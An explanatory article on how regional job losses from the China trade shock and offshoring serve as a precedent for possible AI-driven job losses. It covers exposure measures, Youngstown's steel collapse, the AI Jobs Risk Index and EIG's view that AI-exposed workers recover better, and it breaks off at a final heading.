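# Brain drain, offshoring and factory regions as a precedent for job loss from AI

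## How factory regions lost their work, and why AI is compared with it

From the 1990s onward, many regions that depended on manufacturing lost much of that work to foreign producers. In the United States, parts of the Midwest and South lost the most, and industrial districts in Britain, Italy, Spain and other rich countries had similar losses. Economists call the main episode the China shock, meaning the rapid rise of Chinese manufactured exports, fastest from 2000 to 2007, and the job losses it caused elsewhere. By analogy, some economists and journalists now write of an "AI shock", a possible wave of job losses from artificial intelligence, but they disagree about how useful the China shock is as a guide to it.

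Much of the research comes from three economists, David Autor of MIT, David Dorn of the University of Zurich and Gordon Hanson of Harvard. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) cites official figures that put manufacturing at 13.1% of US employment in 2000 and 8.5% in 2019. If the part of that fall due to China had been spread evenly over the country, it might have passed almost unnoticed, because roughly 30 million American jobs end every year through layoffs and closures, even outside recessions, according to *AI versus the China Shock* by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank in Washington. But the losses were clustered, so economists needed a map of local labour markets to study them.

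### Commuting zones

The usual unit is the commuting zone, a group of counties within which most people both live and work. Researchers at the US Department of Agriculture drew up the first set in the 1980s, because county lines cut across real labour markets and the existing metropolitan areas told them little about rural counties. USDA Economic Research Service's *Commuting Zones and Labor Market Areas* sets out the method. For counties *a* and *b*, count the people who live in one and work in the other, in both directions, and divide by the smaller of the two workforces:

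$$P_{ab} = \frac{C_{ab} + C_{ba}}{\min(W_a, W_b)}$$

A computer program joins the two counties with the strongest tie into one unit, then joins the pair with the next strongest tie, and so on. The current version stops when the average tie between any two remaining units drops below about 2.3%.

The results can include odd zones, such as one on a preliminary 2020 map that combines San Diego with counties near Lake Tahoe, about nine hours away by car. The studies of the China shock use the 1990 map, which has 722 zones in the continental United States. An expert had moved misplaced counties on that map by hand, without writing down the rules.

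### Offshoring, import competition and automation

Factories cut jobs for several reasons, which people often confuse in public debate. In offshoring, a firm closes its local plant and moves production to another country. In import competition, a foreign producer undersells the local one, which then shrinks or closes. With automation, the plant stays open and may even produce more than before, but machines do part of the work.

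Most regional studies measure import competition and cannot cleanly separate it from offshoring, because an iPhone that the contractor Foxconn assembles in China for Apple enters the trade figures the same way as a Chinese company's own shoes. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) reports that plants working under contract to multinationals accounted for 55% of China's manufacturing exports between 1995 and 2005. It also cites research by Boehm and colleagues, who traced much of the fall in US factory employment after 1990 to American multinationals that were expanding abroad at the same time. In France, however, job losses followed imports that competed with a firm's own products, and not imports of the kind of parts it bought. So when politicians call the whole episode "offshoring", they include a good deal of ordinary import competition, though the regional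 figures cannot show how much.

The effects of automation are easier to separate from those of Chinese imports, at least geographically. Autor and his co-authors found little correlation between a zone's exposure to Chinese imports and its exposure to machines that replace routine work.

Their measure of import competition, trade exposure, takes the growth of Chinese imports in each industry and weights it by that industry's share of local jobs. For zone *i*:

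$$\Delta IP_i = \sum_j s_{ij}\,\frac{\Delta M_j}{Y_j + M_j - X_j}$$

Here *s* is industry *j*'s share of the zone's employment, and Δ*M* is the growth in US imports of that industry's goods from China. The denominator is domestic absorption, the total US purchases of those goods, calculated as US shipments plus imports minus exports. If furniture makers employ a fifth of a zone's workers, and the growth in Chinese furniture imports equals 30% of the US furniture market, furniture adds six percentage points to the zone's exposure.

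A place's exposure to Chinese imports therefore depended as much on what it made as on how much it made. Eriksson, Russ and colleagues (2019) compare two zones in Texas in *Trade Shocks and the Shifting Landscape of U.S. Manufacturing*, measuring exposure in dollars of extra Chinese imports per worker. One zone in the panhandle had more than 20% of its jobs in manufacturing in 1990 but an exposure of only $186. The zone around El Paso had about half that share of its jobs in manufacturing and an exposure of $3,501.

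### How the factories came to small towns

In 1910 American manufacturing had not spread far beyond New England, Pennsylvania and the shores of the Great Lakes. It then moved first into Illinois, Indiana and southern Michigan, and later into the South. Autor, Dorn and Hanson, in *Trading Places*, date most of the move out of the northern cities to between 1920 and 1980. In their account, advertising, finance, insurance and other business services, and later information technology, grew in those cities and pushed manufacturing out to smaller towns in the Midwestern hinterland, the South and the Southeast.

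Eriksson and her co-authors use the product cycle, an idea the economist Raymond Vernon put forward in 1966, to explain why some goods moved further than others. While a product is new, its makers need skilled people and rich customers nearby. Once production becomes routine, low wages matter more, and the work moves to cheaper places, first within the country and eventually abroad.

To test this, they took the growth in imports from China after 1990, industry by industry, and estimated which zones those imports would have hit in earlier years, given where each industry's workers then were. In 1910 the most exposed zones would have been the leading industrial districts, where school enrolment was high and patents were numerous. The correlation between exposure and patents per head was 0.48 in 1910 but only 0.06 in 1990, by which time more exposed zones tended to have less schooling. The tenth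 of zones most exposed in 1910 still ranked first among the ten groups as late as 1974. By 1991 it had fallen to fourth, and the group that ranked seventh in 1910 had become the most exposed.

If China had opened up a generation earlier, its exports would have hit richer and better-educated places. Something similar happened when Japan's exports surged between 1975 and 1985. They hit more educated areas, and later studies found little or no net effect on employment there.

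The towns that received the factories clearly gained at first. US manufacturing employment nearly doubled between 1940 and 1960, and in many areas factories supplied 30% to 50% of all jobs. Even from 1974 to 1990, when manufacturing's share of national employment fell from 21% to 15%, its share of local employment rose in 251 of 720 zones. The jobs paid well for people who had not been to college. Autor and colleagues calculate that in 2000, 40% of factory workers without a four-year degree were among the best-paid third of all American earners, compared with 23% of such workers in other sectors.

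Many of these towns came to depend on a narrow set of products, as Hickory, North Carolina, did on furniture, and had little else to fall back on if buyers went elsewhere.

### The China shock

China's own reforms set the timing. In 1992 Deng Xiaoping extended his "reform and opening" programme to foreign trade and investment. Workers left farms for city factories, private firms replaced inefficient state ones, and foreign companies brought capital and technology. Between 1998 and 2007 output per worker in Chinese manufacturing grew by 8% a year.

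Two legal steps then eased China's access to the American market. In 2000 the United States granted China permanent normal trade relations, so the ordinary tariff rates on Chinese goods no longer had to be renewed each year. In 2001 China joined the World Trade Organization, which administers the rules of international trade.

China's share of US spending on manufactured goods rose from 0.7% in 1991 to 2.0% in 2000, then to 7.9% in 2007. After that it barely changed, and Autor and colleagues put it at 8.1% in 2012. Because the surge lasted only about a decade, economists could later study what happened to the affected places once competition from Chinese imports had stopped growing.

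By EIG's count, 82% of American workers were in industries where Chinese imports did not rise at all relative to output between 1991 and 2007. About 5%, or some 6 million people, were in industries where they rose by 15 percentage points or more. The rise was 77 points in footwear, 70 in toys and sporting goods, and 54 in computers and related equipment. Economists still dispute how many jobs were lost as a result. MIT Sloan's *What is China shock?* puts the loss at 1 million manufacturing jobs by 2007, and other estimates are higher.

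### What economists expected

Economists had known for two centuries that trade harms some people while benefiting others. They expected the losses to be spread widely, with little effect on any one place, because workers move. If the furniture factories of Hickory closed, some of their workers would find other jobs nearby and some would leave for growing cities. The extra supply of labour would then lower pay slightly for everyone with similar skills, in Houston or Miami as much as in Hickory. Economists therefore concluded in early assessments that trade with low-wage countries would have only modest effects on American workers.

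Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025), in *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, list the ways workers were expected, in theory, to adjust. They could move into and out of employment, switch from manufacturing to another sector, or leave for another labour market, and young workers could replace those who retired. None of these worked as well as expected, and factory workers in the exposed zones became less likely to move away.

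The result surprised most economists, though earlier research should perhaps have made it less surprising. Studies from the 1990s had found that people who lose their jobs in mass layoffs tend to earn less for the rest of their working lives, and a study from 2000 had found that less-educated workers rarely leave an area after a downturn there. The standard models of trade left out both findings.

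One lesson economists drew was to separate a shock's effects on the jobs in a region (place effects) from its effects on the workers who were there when it hit (people effects). For example, a town can gain many new jobs even if its former machinists never find another good one.

### Who leaves, and who could rebuild

Human capital is the economists' term for the education and skills of a person or of a region's whole population. Brain drain is the loss of educated people from a region or country through migration. Economists had hoped that laid-off factory workers would move to where the jobs were. Brain drain is easy to confuse with that movement because people leave in both cases, but it takes away the young graduates whom a new employer would want to hire. A region can lose too many graduates while too few of its laid-off workers leave.

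A shortage of graduates in a factory town also doesn't prove that graduates left. The product-cycle evidence shows that the industries China later undercut had been moving for decades towards places where people had less schooling. By 1990, before most of the imports arrived, the zones exposed to them were already behind in schooling.

### The comparison with AI

Trade exposure measures goods that have already arrived. Most of the possible job losses from AI lie in the future, so researchers measure AI exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. EIG takes its scores from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had human experts and an early version of GPT-4 judge whether AI could cut the time needed for each task by at least half. Fewer than 1% of American workers hold jobs in which 90% of the tasks meet that test, and about 27% hold jobs in which at least half do.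 These scores are judgements about what AI could do, made several generations of models ago, and do not forecast who will lose a job. *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* (2026), from Digital Planet, a research group at Tufts University, uses a separate term, "vulnerability", for the likelihood that exposure leads to job loss or major restructuring.

The comparison with factory regions spread widely in 2026, and people draw opposite conclusions from it. Jick and Usher (2026), in *Why AI Could Create More Places Like Youngstown, Ohio*, offer Youngstown as a warning. It is a steel city whose mills began to close in 1977, well before Chinese imports mattered. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, thinks AI "is following the same playbook" as the China shock and counts that as good news, because cheap Chinese inputs also helped American businesses to grow. Rogelberg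 (2026), in *‘The gains will be substantial’*, contrasts Slok's view with that of Autor, who expects AI to displace workers but says it "will not be, in any sense, a repeat of the China trade shock", because it will affect functions within many jobs instead of particular industries and regions.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether the same kind of harm will recur, whether it will fall on the same places, and whether the same remedies apply. The harm in question is job loss that is concentrated in certain places, outlasts its cause and leaves people stranded. AI could do equal damage in different places, such as Boston rather than Hickory. As for remedies, *The China shock hollowed out factory towns* (Angelo, 2026) quotes JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, as saying that the government's promise to retrain factory workers after the North American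 Free Trade Agreement "didn't work". That failure may be weak evidence about retraining for accountants, and a tariff on furniture has no obvious counterpart for software that a firm runs in its own offices.

Digital Planet expects AI to hollow out the technology hubs and university towns it calls "Wired Belts", as offshoring hollowed out factory regions. EIG thinks AI will mainly affect educated, well-paid people, in places better able to recover than the factory towns were. The US vice-president, JD Vance, blames the loss of industry on cheap labour, whether firms found it overseas or brought it in through immigration. In *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit*, Vance (2025) presents new technology, including AI, as the way to raise the value of American work and bring industry back.

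## The view that AI will hollow out places as offshoring did

People who hold this view expect that AI will put individuals out of work and that whole places will decline as a result, as factory towns did. They think the United States is no better prepared this time. In *Resilience tested*, former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo writes that her father lost his job of 30 years at 56, when Bulova closed its watch factory in Providence, Rhode Island, and moved production overseas. She says he got no effective help finding other work, and that with AI this is "history we are about to repeat".

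### How the loss of one kind of work spreads

The argument begins with a place that depends on one kind of work, such as a city where software firms pay most of the good wages. If AI lets each firm write the same amount of software with fewer programmers, the firms will hire less and then cut staff, unless customers want a lot more software. Digital Planet argues that this can happen even where AI only assists people, because a firm whose staff get more done needs to recruit less, which tends to affect beginners first. Since all the firms are doing this at about the same time, a programmer who loses a job at one can't easily find a job at another.

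The damage then reaches people whose work AI cannot do. Programmers who lose their jobs eat out less and put off home repairs, so cooks and roofers lose work too. House prices fall, which reduces the property taxes that pay for schools. Worse schools give families and employers one more reason to choose another city.

Many people stay in places with this kind of decline, although economists expected them to move away. An opinion piece in The Fulcrum gives the example of Mill City, an Oregon timber town where family roots kept people from leaving after the industry declined. With AI, moving may also help less than it used to. A laid-off steelworker could look for work in Houston, but a programmer who leaves San Jose may find employers in Seattle and Boston cutting the same jobs.

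Workers who lose their jobs could also retrain. But Nicholas Lalla (2026), in *AI Is Exposing America's Broken Jobs System*, argues that the United States never built a system to help people learn new skills and find work after layoffs. In Case Western Reserve University's *Weatherhead's David Clingingsmith discusses AI and automation* (2025), the economist David Clingingsmith, by contrast, credits unions, retraining and other protections with helping factory workers adapt to automation in the 1970s and 1980s, but says that today's knowledge workers have none of these. If either is right, an accountant who loses her job to AI will have little to fall back on.

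### Youngstown

Youngstown, Ohio, went through nearly all of this. Jick and Usher see it as an example of the harm done when the country "stands idly by" while markets force sudden change on a town.

On 19 September 1977, the Youngstown Sheet and Tube Company announced production cuts at its Campbell Works, and about 5,000 people lost their jobs. One of them, George Chonock, aged 62, learned on a Monday that Thursday would be his last day, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2015). Congress did not require 60 days' notice of mass layoffs until 1988. The Brier Hill mill closed in 1979, U.S. Steel shut two more works in 1980, and Republic Steel closed its Youngstown mill in 1985. By 1992 the city's steel mills employed only about 1,000 people, down from 40,000 after the Second World War.

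The Campbell layoffs eliminated only about 2% of the area's jobs. Yet within five years, according to the journalist Vince Guerrieri in Belt Magazine, the Mahoning Valley had lost 50,000 jobs. It is unclear how many of them disappeared because steelworkers had stopped spending. One estimate puts the losses at 15,000 jobs in steel and 35,000 in related industries, while another puts them at 40,000 in manufacturing as a whole. By the second estimate, the area also lost 400 businesses that had depended on the mills and between 33% and 75% of its school tax revenue. Youngstown had well over 150,000 people in the mid-20th century and now has fewer than 65,000. Magzter's *What Happens When Robots Take Our Jobs*, a reprint from The Atlantic that also presents the city as a warning, describes a psychological and cultural breakdown as well as an economic one.

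The Youngstown closures came more than a decade before the China shock, so it didn't cause them. They weren't offshoring in the strict sense either. Bob on Books' *Growing Up in Working Class Youngstown* (2017) quotes the company's announcement that it would concentrate production at a works near Chicago.

Foreign competition played a part. American steel imports had grown from 146,000 tons in 1946 to 24 million in 1978, and many people in Youngstown accused Japanese firms of selling below cost, as The New York Review of Books reported at the time. They also blamed the federal government for its costly environmental rules. But the mills were old, and a 1969 merger had left Sheet and Tube with debts and with owners in New Orleans. The American steel industry then shrank from 98 million tons in 1978 to 70 million in 1984, so some of those 50,000 jobs would probably have gone even if the Campbell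 Works had stayed open.

If anything, this mixture of causes strengthens the analogy, because it means a place that depends heavily enough on one industry can collapse without any Chinese imports. Pittsburgh was a steel city too, but it had a broader economy to begin with and later recovered.

The phrase "stands idly by" is less fair. Campbell workers qualified for special federal payments because steel imports had risen, and Commonweal reported that with state and industry benefits they collected between $600 and $800 a month. The federal payments were temporary, and no new employer of the same size replaced the mills.

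### Old factory towns or office cities

Youngstown's example shows how a place declines but is little help in predicting which places AI will hit. People who expect AI to hollow out places as offshoring did are split into two camps over which places those will be.

In the older version of this view, automation hurts the same factory towns again. *AI and American Dynamism*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, cites a 2019 Brookings Institution study that judged routine physical and mental work the easiest to automate. On that basis, automation would hit rural areas hardest, and the Midwest and South could see a repeat of the 1990s and early 2000s. Brookings changed its forecast after the arrival of generative AI, which is good at the non-routine mental work that people do in offices.

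The older version of this view still has some support. In *The China Shock in the AI Era*, Yasheng Huang (2026) warns that the dominance of Chinese manufacturing and the rise of AI could together cause massive strains. Factory towns are the obvious place for both to be felt at once. Data centres won't necessarily help these towns. Michael Hicks, an economist at Ball State University in Indiana, expects some places with data centres to get projects that use a lot of land and capital but few people. He thinks the most visible differences AI produces will be between places rather than between people.

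In the newer version of this view, cities that depend on office work decline as factory towns did. Its main advocate is Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, who chairs Digital Planet and led the work on its American AI Jobs Risk Index. He calls the places at risk the "Wired Belt", which includes the coasts and the areas around universities.

### The American AI Jobs Risk Index

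The index covers 784 occupations and 530 metropolitan and non-metropolitan areas. Digital Planet published it in March 2026 with figures for the next two to five years:

| Adoption of AI | Jobs lost | Annual income lost |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2.7 million | $200 billion |
| Median | 9.3 million | $757 billion |
| Fast | 19.5 million | $1.5 trillion |

Angelo pairs the 9.3 million lost jobs with $200 billion, but that sum comes from the slow case. The median case is a loss of about 6% of American jobs and 7.5% of wages and salaries, or roughly $81,000 for each lost job. These workers are well paid, which is why their spending would matter so much to the places where they live.

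Digital Planet's *AI and the Emerging Geography of American Job Risk Methodology* explains how the researchers estimate job losses for each occupation. They start with what people used Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot for in 2025. For each work activity, they estimate how much of this use handed a task over to the AI, and compare that with how often workers across the economy do the activity. This gives only a ranking, so to get percentages they assume that AI already does 25% of the most affected tasks and scale the others to match.

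Next they project the figures forward, on the assumption that automation follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. If AI now does a share *a* of some task, its later share is

$$a' = \frac{a\,e^{d}}{1 - a + a\,e^{d}}$$

where *d* is the distance along the curve. The researchers set *d* at 5 for the median case. A task that is 1% automated today then becomes 60% automated, and one at 10% reaches 94%.

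They now subtract the automated work from each occupation and look at what remains. There is less of it, which lowers the demand for workers. It may also need more or less expertise than before, which changes how many people are qualified to do it. David Autor and Neil Thompson had estimated how both kinds of change affected employment in recent decades, and Digital Planet applies their coefficients:

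$$L = 1 - e^{\,\beta_1 \Delta x + \beta_2 \Delta q}$$

Here *L* is the share of jobs lost in the occupation, Δ*x* is the change in expertise and Δ*q* is the change in the quantity of tasks. For physical occupations, the researchers reduce the loss by a third, by two thirds or to zero. They then multiply each occupation's loss by the number of people who do that job in each area, and use median wages to calculate the lost income.

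The Fletcher School's *Fletcher's Digital Planet launches American AI Jobs Risk Index* projects the largest job losses for writers and authors, at 57%, followed by computer programmers and web designers at 55%. Among metropolitan areas, San Jose, the centre of Silicon Valley, has the highest projected loss, at 9.9%. The 25 worst-affected areas include the university towns of Durham–Chapel Hill, Boulder, Ithaca, Madison and Ann Arbor. Manufacturing would lose only 4.3% of its jobs, mostly in better-paid office roles, and the factory city of Kokomo, Indiana, is among the places that would lose least.

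Chakravorti told Angelo that 14 "knowledge-driven metros" face 3.6 times the job loss of traditional manufacturing and more than five times the income loss. The 14 include San Jose, Raleigh-Durham, New York, Seattle and Boston. Chakravorti did not explain the comparison. If he meant shares of local jobs, the manufacturing areas must lose less than 3% on average, because no metropolitan area loses more than 9.9%.

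### What drives the figures

The most important number is *d*, the distance along the curve, and the data don't determine it. The task that starts at 1% reaches 17% if *d* is 3 instead of 5, and 92% if *d* is 7. The methodology includes no way to convert *d* into calendar years, so "two to five years" is a separate judgement. Digital Planet identifies 33 occupations, with 4.9 million workers, whose losses range from under 10% to over 40% depending on how fast firms adopt AI. It describes the results as scenarios, not a forecast.

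The projection also depends on how people used chatbots in 2025. A task they gave to a chatbot only occasionally can end up mostly automated, but a task they never gave to one stays at zero however far ahead the projection runs. The coefficients come from decades in which occupations changed far more gradually than in this projection.

The index's low figures for factory towns depend heavily on its discount for physical work, which is reasonable for chatbots because they cannot do that work. But robots that could weld, lift and pack would remove the reason for the discount, so the index is no evidence against the older version of the view.

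Digital Planet also leaves out any new jobs that AI creates, saying that good data on them do not yet exist, so its totals count jobs lost rather than the net change in employment. It also leaves out indirect losses, which would raise the totals. Dishwashers and roofers are given a loss of under 1%, wherever they live, because the index counts only the work that AI does directly. In Youngstown, many people lost jobs in shops that had nothing to do with making steel. The index therefore covers only the first part of the argument, that a place depends on one kind of work and demand for that work falls. It does not estimate whether local spending and taxes would then fall, or whether people would move or retrain. EIG, which expects a better recovery this time, disagrees mainly about these later effects.

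Even so, 9.9% of jobs in San Jose is much more than the 2% lost at the Campbell Works. If the median case is anywhere near right and the losses come within a few years, Chakravorti has good reason to worry about nearby shops and restaurants.

### Displaced professionals as a political force

Chakravorti expects the Wired Belt to influence politics as the Rust Belt did. In 2016 voters in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin helped elect Donald Trump, who told them trade deals had cheated them. Linkon and Russo (2017), in *Economic Nationalism and the Half-Life of Deindustrialization*, trace these voters' resentment to closures like Youngstown's, 40 years earlier. Chakravorti thinks displaced professionals would be more forceful, because they write well, understand data and marketing, and "know their congressman's phone number".

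There are some early signs of a reaction. Digital Planet counts four times as much AI legislation in the states most at risk as in the safest ones, although California and New York might well regulate a new technology regardless of its effect on jobs. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. In *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, the former congressman Tom Perriello (2026) reports from the campaign trail that working people see the effort to override those laws as another NAFTA. Huang notes that limits on data centres won more than 70% of the vote in 30 local contests in the November 2026 midterm elections. Those votes are weak evidence of concern about jobs, since people also worry about the electricity and water that data centres use.

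Being articulate may give voters less political influence than living in a swing state. The Rust Belt had influence partly because its states could go either way. Bove (2026) reports in *AI anxiety is mostly a blue state problem* that the counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024. Angry voters in San Jose or Boston would therefore mostly add to existing Democratic majorities. They could still pressure their own party, donate money and lobby. If that worked, Washington would presumably send help sooner than it did to Youngstown, and the Wired Belt would be less likely to end up like the Rust Belt.

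## The view that AI will hit people and places better able to recover

The Economic Innovation Group (EIG) and Digital Planet expect AI to threaten much the same people, well-paid office workers in educated places, but EIG sees this as a reason to worry less. Its chief economist, Adam Ozimek, published the argument in June 2026 with Nathan Goldschlag and Jason Harrison. They think experts who failed to foresee the harm from Chinese imports now wrongly expect any large loss of jobs to do lasting harm. In their view, the imports did lasting harm only to certain workers in certain kinds of places, and AI mostly threatens different workers and places.

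### Two groups of exposed workers

To compare the two shocks, EIG first measured each worker's exposure to Chinese imports by import growth in his or her industry. It then took the most exposed 5%, the 6 million people whose industries had import growth of at least 15 percentage points. Another 14% had some exposure, but less than that. The 6 million made up roughly a third of the manufacturing workforce. They included people who made tyres and electrical machinery, as well as shoemakers and toymakers, who faced far larger increases.

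Six million is several times the number of jobs lost, which EIG estimates at between 1 million and 2 million. EIG defends counting the larger group by arguing that some threatened firms adapted without layoffs, and that people who lost a job and soon found another were still badly affected.

Industry is a poor guide to who is exposed to AI, because programmers and accountants work in nearly every industry. EIG therefore sorts people by occupation, using exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). That paper divides 19,265 tasks from a government database of occupations into three classes. Tasks in the first class have no exposure, because a language model would save little time on them or make the result worse. A chatbot alone could halve the time needed for tasks in the second class. Tasks in the third would also need software built on top of the chatbot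 to save that much time. EIG describes tasks in both the second and third classes as ones AI can do, though a person might still have to do half of the work.

Nobody knows what share of a job's tasks AI must take over before the job disappears, and the answer also depends on which tasks they are. Papanikolaou (2025), in *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”*, gives the example of telephone operators, whose whole job disappeared when exchanges became automatic. Software that files an economist's expenses, by contrast, leaves her more time for economics. EIG deals with the uncertainty by repeating its comparison at several cut-offs, from 50% to 90% of a job's tasks.

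At every cut-off for AI exposure, the exposed workers are more educated than those who were exposed to Chinese imports. About 60% of the import group had no education beyond high school and only 6% had an advanced degree, according to Ozimek in *China Shock vs the AI Shock* (2026), an episode of The New Bazaar, which EIG sponsors. In the broadest AI group, 17% stopped at high school and 18% have an advanced degree. In the narrowest group, people with advanced degrees outnumber those who stopped at high school by three to one.

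Part of this gap exists because Americans now spend longer in education. The share of workers with a high school diploma or less fell from about 48% in the early 1990s to just over 30% in the early 2020s. So EIG also compared each group with the workforce of its own time. The import group was 10.4 percentage points more likely than other workers to have stopped at high school, while the AI groups are between 13.7 and 24.1 points less likely.

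The AI group is also better paid than the import group. About a third of the import group were among the best-paid third of all earners, so as a group they were neither rich nor poor. For the AI group, the share is 43% at the broadest cut-off and nearly two thirds at the narrowest.

These results depend on the accuracy of the task scores, and Ozimek agrees that measuring exposure to AI is "definitely guesswork". The people who rated the tasks knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations. They were judging models of the GPT-3.5 generation and software that mostly did not exist yet. Using the human ratings, Eloundou and colleagues found that 3% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to a chatbot alone, and up to 49% did when all of that possible software was included.

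Newer models would raise many of the exposure scores, but the finding about education could still hold. In 2023, the jobs that relied most on science and critical thinking had relatively low exposure. If AI can now do more of that work, the exposed group would be even more educated, but the jobs that a laid-off analyst might have hoped to move into would also be more exposed.

### Do better-paid workers recover?

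EIG's main evidence that such people cope better comes from the China shock. *Trade Adjustment*, by Autor, Dorn and colleagues, used Social Security records to follow individual workers from 1992 to 2007. It compared otherwise similar manufacturing workers whose industries faced different growth in Chinese imports. Over those 16 years, a worker at the 75th percentile of exposure earned less in total than one at the 25th, and the gap equalled 46% of a year's initial pay.

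Losses varied widely around that average. When the researchers divided workers into thirds by their earlier pay, relative to people of about the same age, the loss was 1.2 years of initial pay in the lowest-paid third, about half that in the middle third, and close to zero in the best-paid third.

The best-paid workers lost about as much as the others at their original employers. They recovered about a quarter of that loss at other manufacturing firms and most of the rest by leaving manufacturing. They also tended to leave before a mass layoff, while low-paid workers were more likely to stay until it happened. Low-paid workers then mostly found jobs in other factories, where Chinese imports could harm them again.

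The comparison with AI is doubtful on this point. An engineer at a computer factory could move to a hospital or a bank because Chinese imports did not compete with either. If AI reaches accounting, law, marketing and programming within the same few years, an accountant will have fewer safe jobs to move to. Moving to another city may not make up for that. Ozimek counts willingness to move among the advantages of skilled workers, but Autor and colleagues found no statistically significant increase in the years that even the best-paid workers spent working outside their original commuting zone.

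EIG also has evidence from other shocks. In the recession after the 2008 financial crisis, educated workers were less likely to lose their jobs, and the economist Danny Yagan found that people with the highest initial earnings were the least likely to be out of work in 2015. Researchers have seen a similar pattern in the decline of coal mining. In more than 80 years of census data, unemployment among the least educated third of workers has usually been at least double that among the most educated third.

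None of these shocks hit educated work in particular. Cardiff Garcia, the host of The New Bazaar, raised that objection with Ozimek, who replied that skilled people have good fallback options and can take a slightly worse job, whereas the least skilled run out of jobs. That is a fair reason to expect less unemployment among professionals, but their pay could still fall. Less skilled workers may also become unemployed instead, because a lawyer who takes a paralegal's job leaves a paralegal looking for work.

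Research on earlier technology is less encouraging than research on imports. Papanikolaou and three co-authors matched patents to the earnings of American workers between 1980 and 2010. Labour-saving technology reduced the earnings of people already in the affected jobs, whether or not they had been to college and whether the work was manual or mental. Even when a technology increased demand for an occupation, many people already in it lost earnings while newcomers gained. In those cases, older workers and those who earned more than their peers lost the most, perhaps because their higher pay had depended on skills that were hard to use elsewhere. Because AI is a technology, these findings probably apply to it more directly than the research on imports does.

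Manning and Aguirre (2026) made the most direct attempt to find out who could cope, in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* They scored 356 occupations on four things that help people through a job loss: savings they can draw on, skills that other occupations use, a dense local labour market and being under 55. They then compared these scores with the AI exposure scores of Eloundou and her co-authors, who included Manning. More exposed occupations tended to score higher on capacity to adapt, with a correlation of 0.50. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt, such as marketing managers and web designers.

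This supports EIG's view, but another 6.1 million highly exposed workers are in the quarter of the workforce least able to adapt. Most are secretaries and general office clerks. The group is about as large as the 6 million people most exposed to Chinese imports. An average for all exposed workers obscures this group's weaker position because it also includes managers and analysts, who are better able to adapt.

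Education itself does not raise a worker's score, and the studies of education that Manning and Aguirre review found conflicting results. One found that laid-off workers with bachelor's degrees lost 20% of their wages, compared with 3% for those who had not finished high school, because the college graduates had more firm-specific training to lose. Another found smaller losses among more educated workers. Manning and Aguirre also warn that a worker whose skills seem transferable today could have far fewer options if AI made whole skills redundant across many occupations.

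### Spread and concentrated losses

The ten commuting zones most exposed to Chinese imports had, on average, 5.8 times the exposure of the average zone, and the next 40 had 3.2 times. For AI, EIG calculates that the top ten zones have only 1.2 times the average exposure.

In a hypothetical example, the United States has 160 million jobs and loses one million of them in a year, spread evenly over the country. Every place loses about 0.6% of its jobs, so a town with 10,000 jobs loses about 60 more than usual. About 30 million American jobs end in a normal year anyway, so the number of jobs that end rises by only about 3%.

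Now suppose the same million jobs all disappear from zones with five million jobs in total, so that these places lose one job in five. At the national rate, about 940,000 of their jobs would have ended that year anyway. The number of people who need new work therefore more than doubles, while local employers have no reason to hire more than before. As people who lost their jobs spend less, shops and restaurants start to lay off staff too.

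The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, can respond to job losses by cutting interest rates. Households and firms then borrow and spend more, and employers hire to meet the extra demand. Suppose a cut creates one million jobs, again spread evenly. If the losses were also spread evenly, every town gets back about as many jobs as it lost. If they were concentrated, the affected zones get only about 3% of the new jobs, or some 30,000. The rest go to places that lost no jobs, where employers competing for workers may push up wages and prices. To replace all the lost jobs in the affected zones, the Fed would have to cut rates so far that the rest of the economy would overheat.

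Ozimek makes the same point about national taxes and spending, although Congress, unlike the Fed, can send money to particular places.

The ratio of 1.2 shows that exposure to AI is widespread, not that it is light. A rough check is to apply EIG's ratios to its shares of exposed workers. In the ten zones most exposed to Chinese imports, 29% of workers would be exposed (5.8 times 5%). In the ten most exposed to AI, the figure would be 32% (1.2 times the 27% of workers in the broadest AI group), and it would be nearly as high in an average zone. If the same proportion of exposed workers lost their jobs in both cases, the worst-hit places would do about as badly as the factory towns did, and most other places would also be in trouble. EIG's comparison is therefore reassuring only if AI puts a much smaller proportion of exposed workers out of a job than Chinese imports did, or if the Fed can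 offset the losses.

Averages for whole commuting zones can also hide a small town that depends on one office. If an insurer's claims centre employs a quarter of the people in a town of a few thousand, it will barely affect the figures for a large zone. The figures also don't show whether a zone's clerks work for 200 employers or for one, and a single employer could decide to replace them all.

Manning and Aguirre also looked at smaller cities, calculating the share of workers in each of 927 areas who are both highly exposed and among the least able to adapt. That share is highest in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, in state capitals such as Frankfort, Kentucky, and in some small towns in New Mexico and Oklahoma. Universities and state governments employ many clerks there, though a state government is unlikely to shut down as a furniture factory might. In San Jose, where Digital Planet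 projects the heaviest job losses, the share is 2.9%, below the average of 3.9%. Nine areas in ten fall between 3.1% and 5.2%, and none is above 6.9%, so office workers at risk are far less concentrated than furniture or shoe workers were.

Education is also supposed to help whole places recover, because educated residents start firms and find new uses for idle workers and buildings. The zones most exposed to Chinese imports had slightly fewer graduates than average, while those most exposed to AI have far more. Ozimek thinks many factory towns are weak partly because their most skilled people left. He would rather build skills in such places before a shock than compensate people afterwards.

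His examples of success are Raleigh and San Jose, which were among the places most exposed to Chinese imports and did well anyway. Both are also on Chakravorti's list of places most at risk from AI. San Jose could lose electronics plants and still have software firms, but software work is now among the most exposed to AI.

### A faster and larger shock

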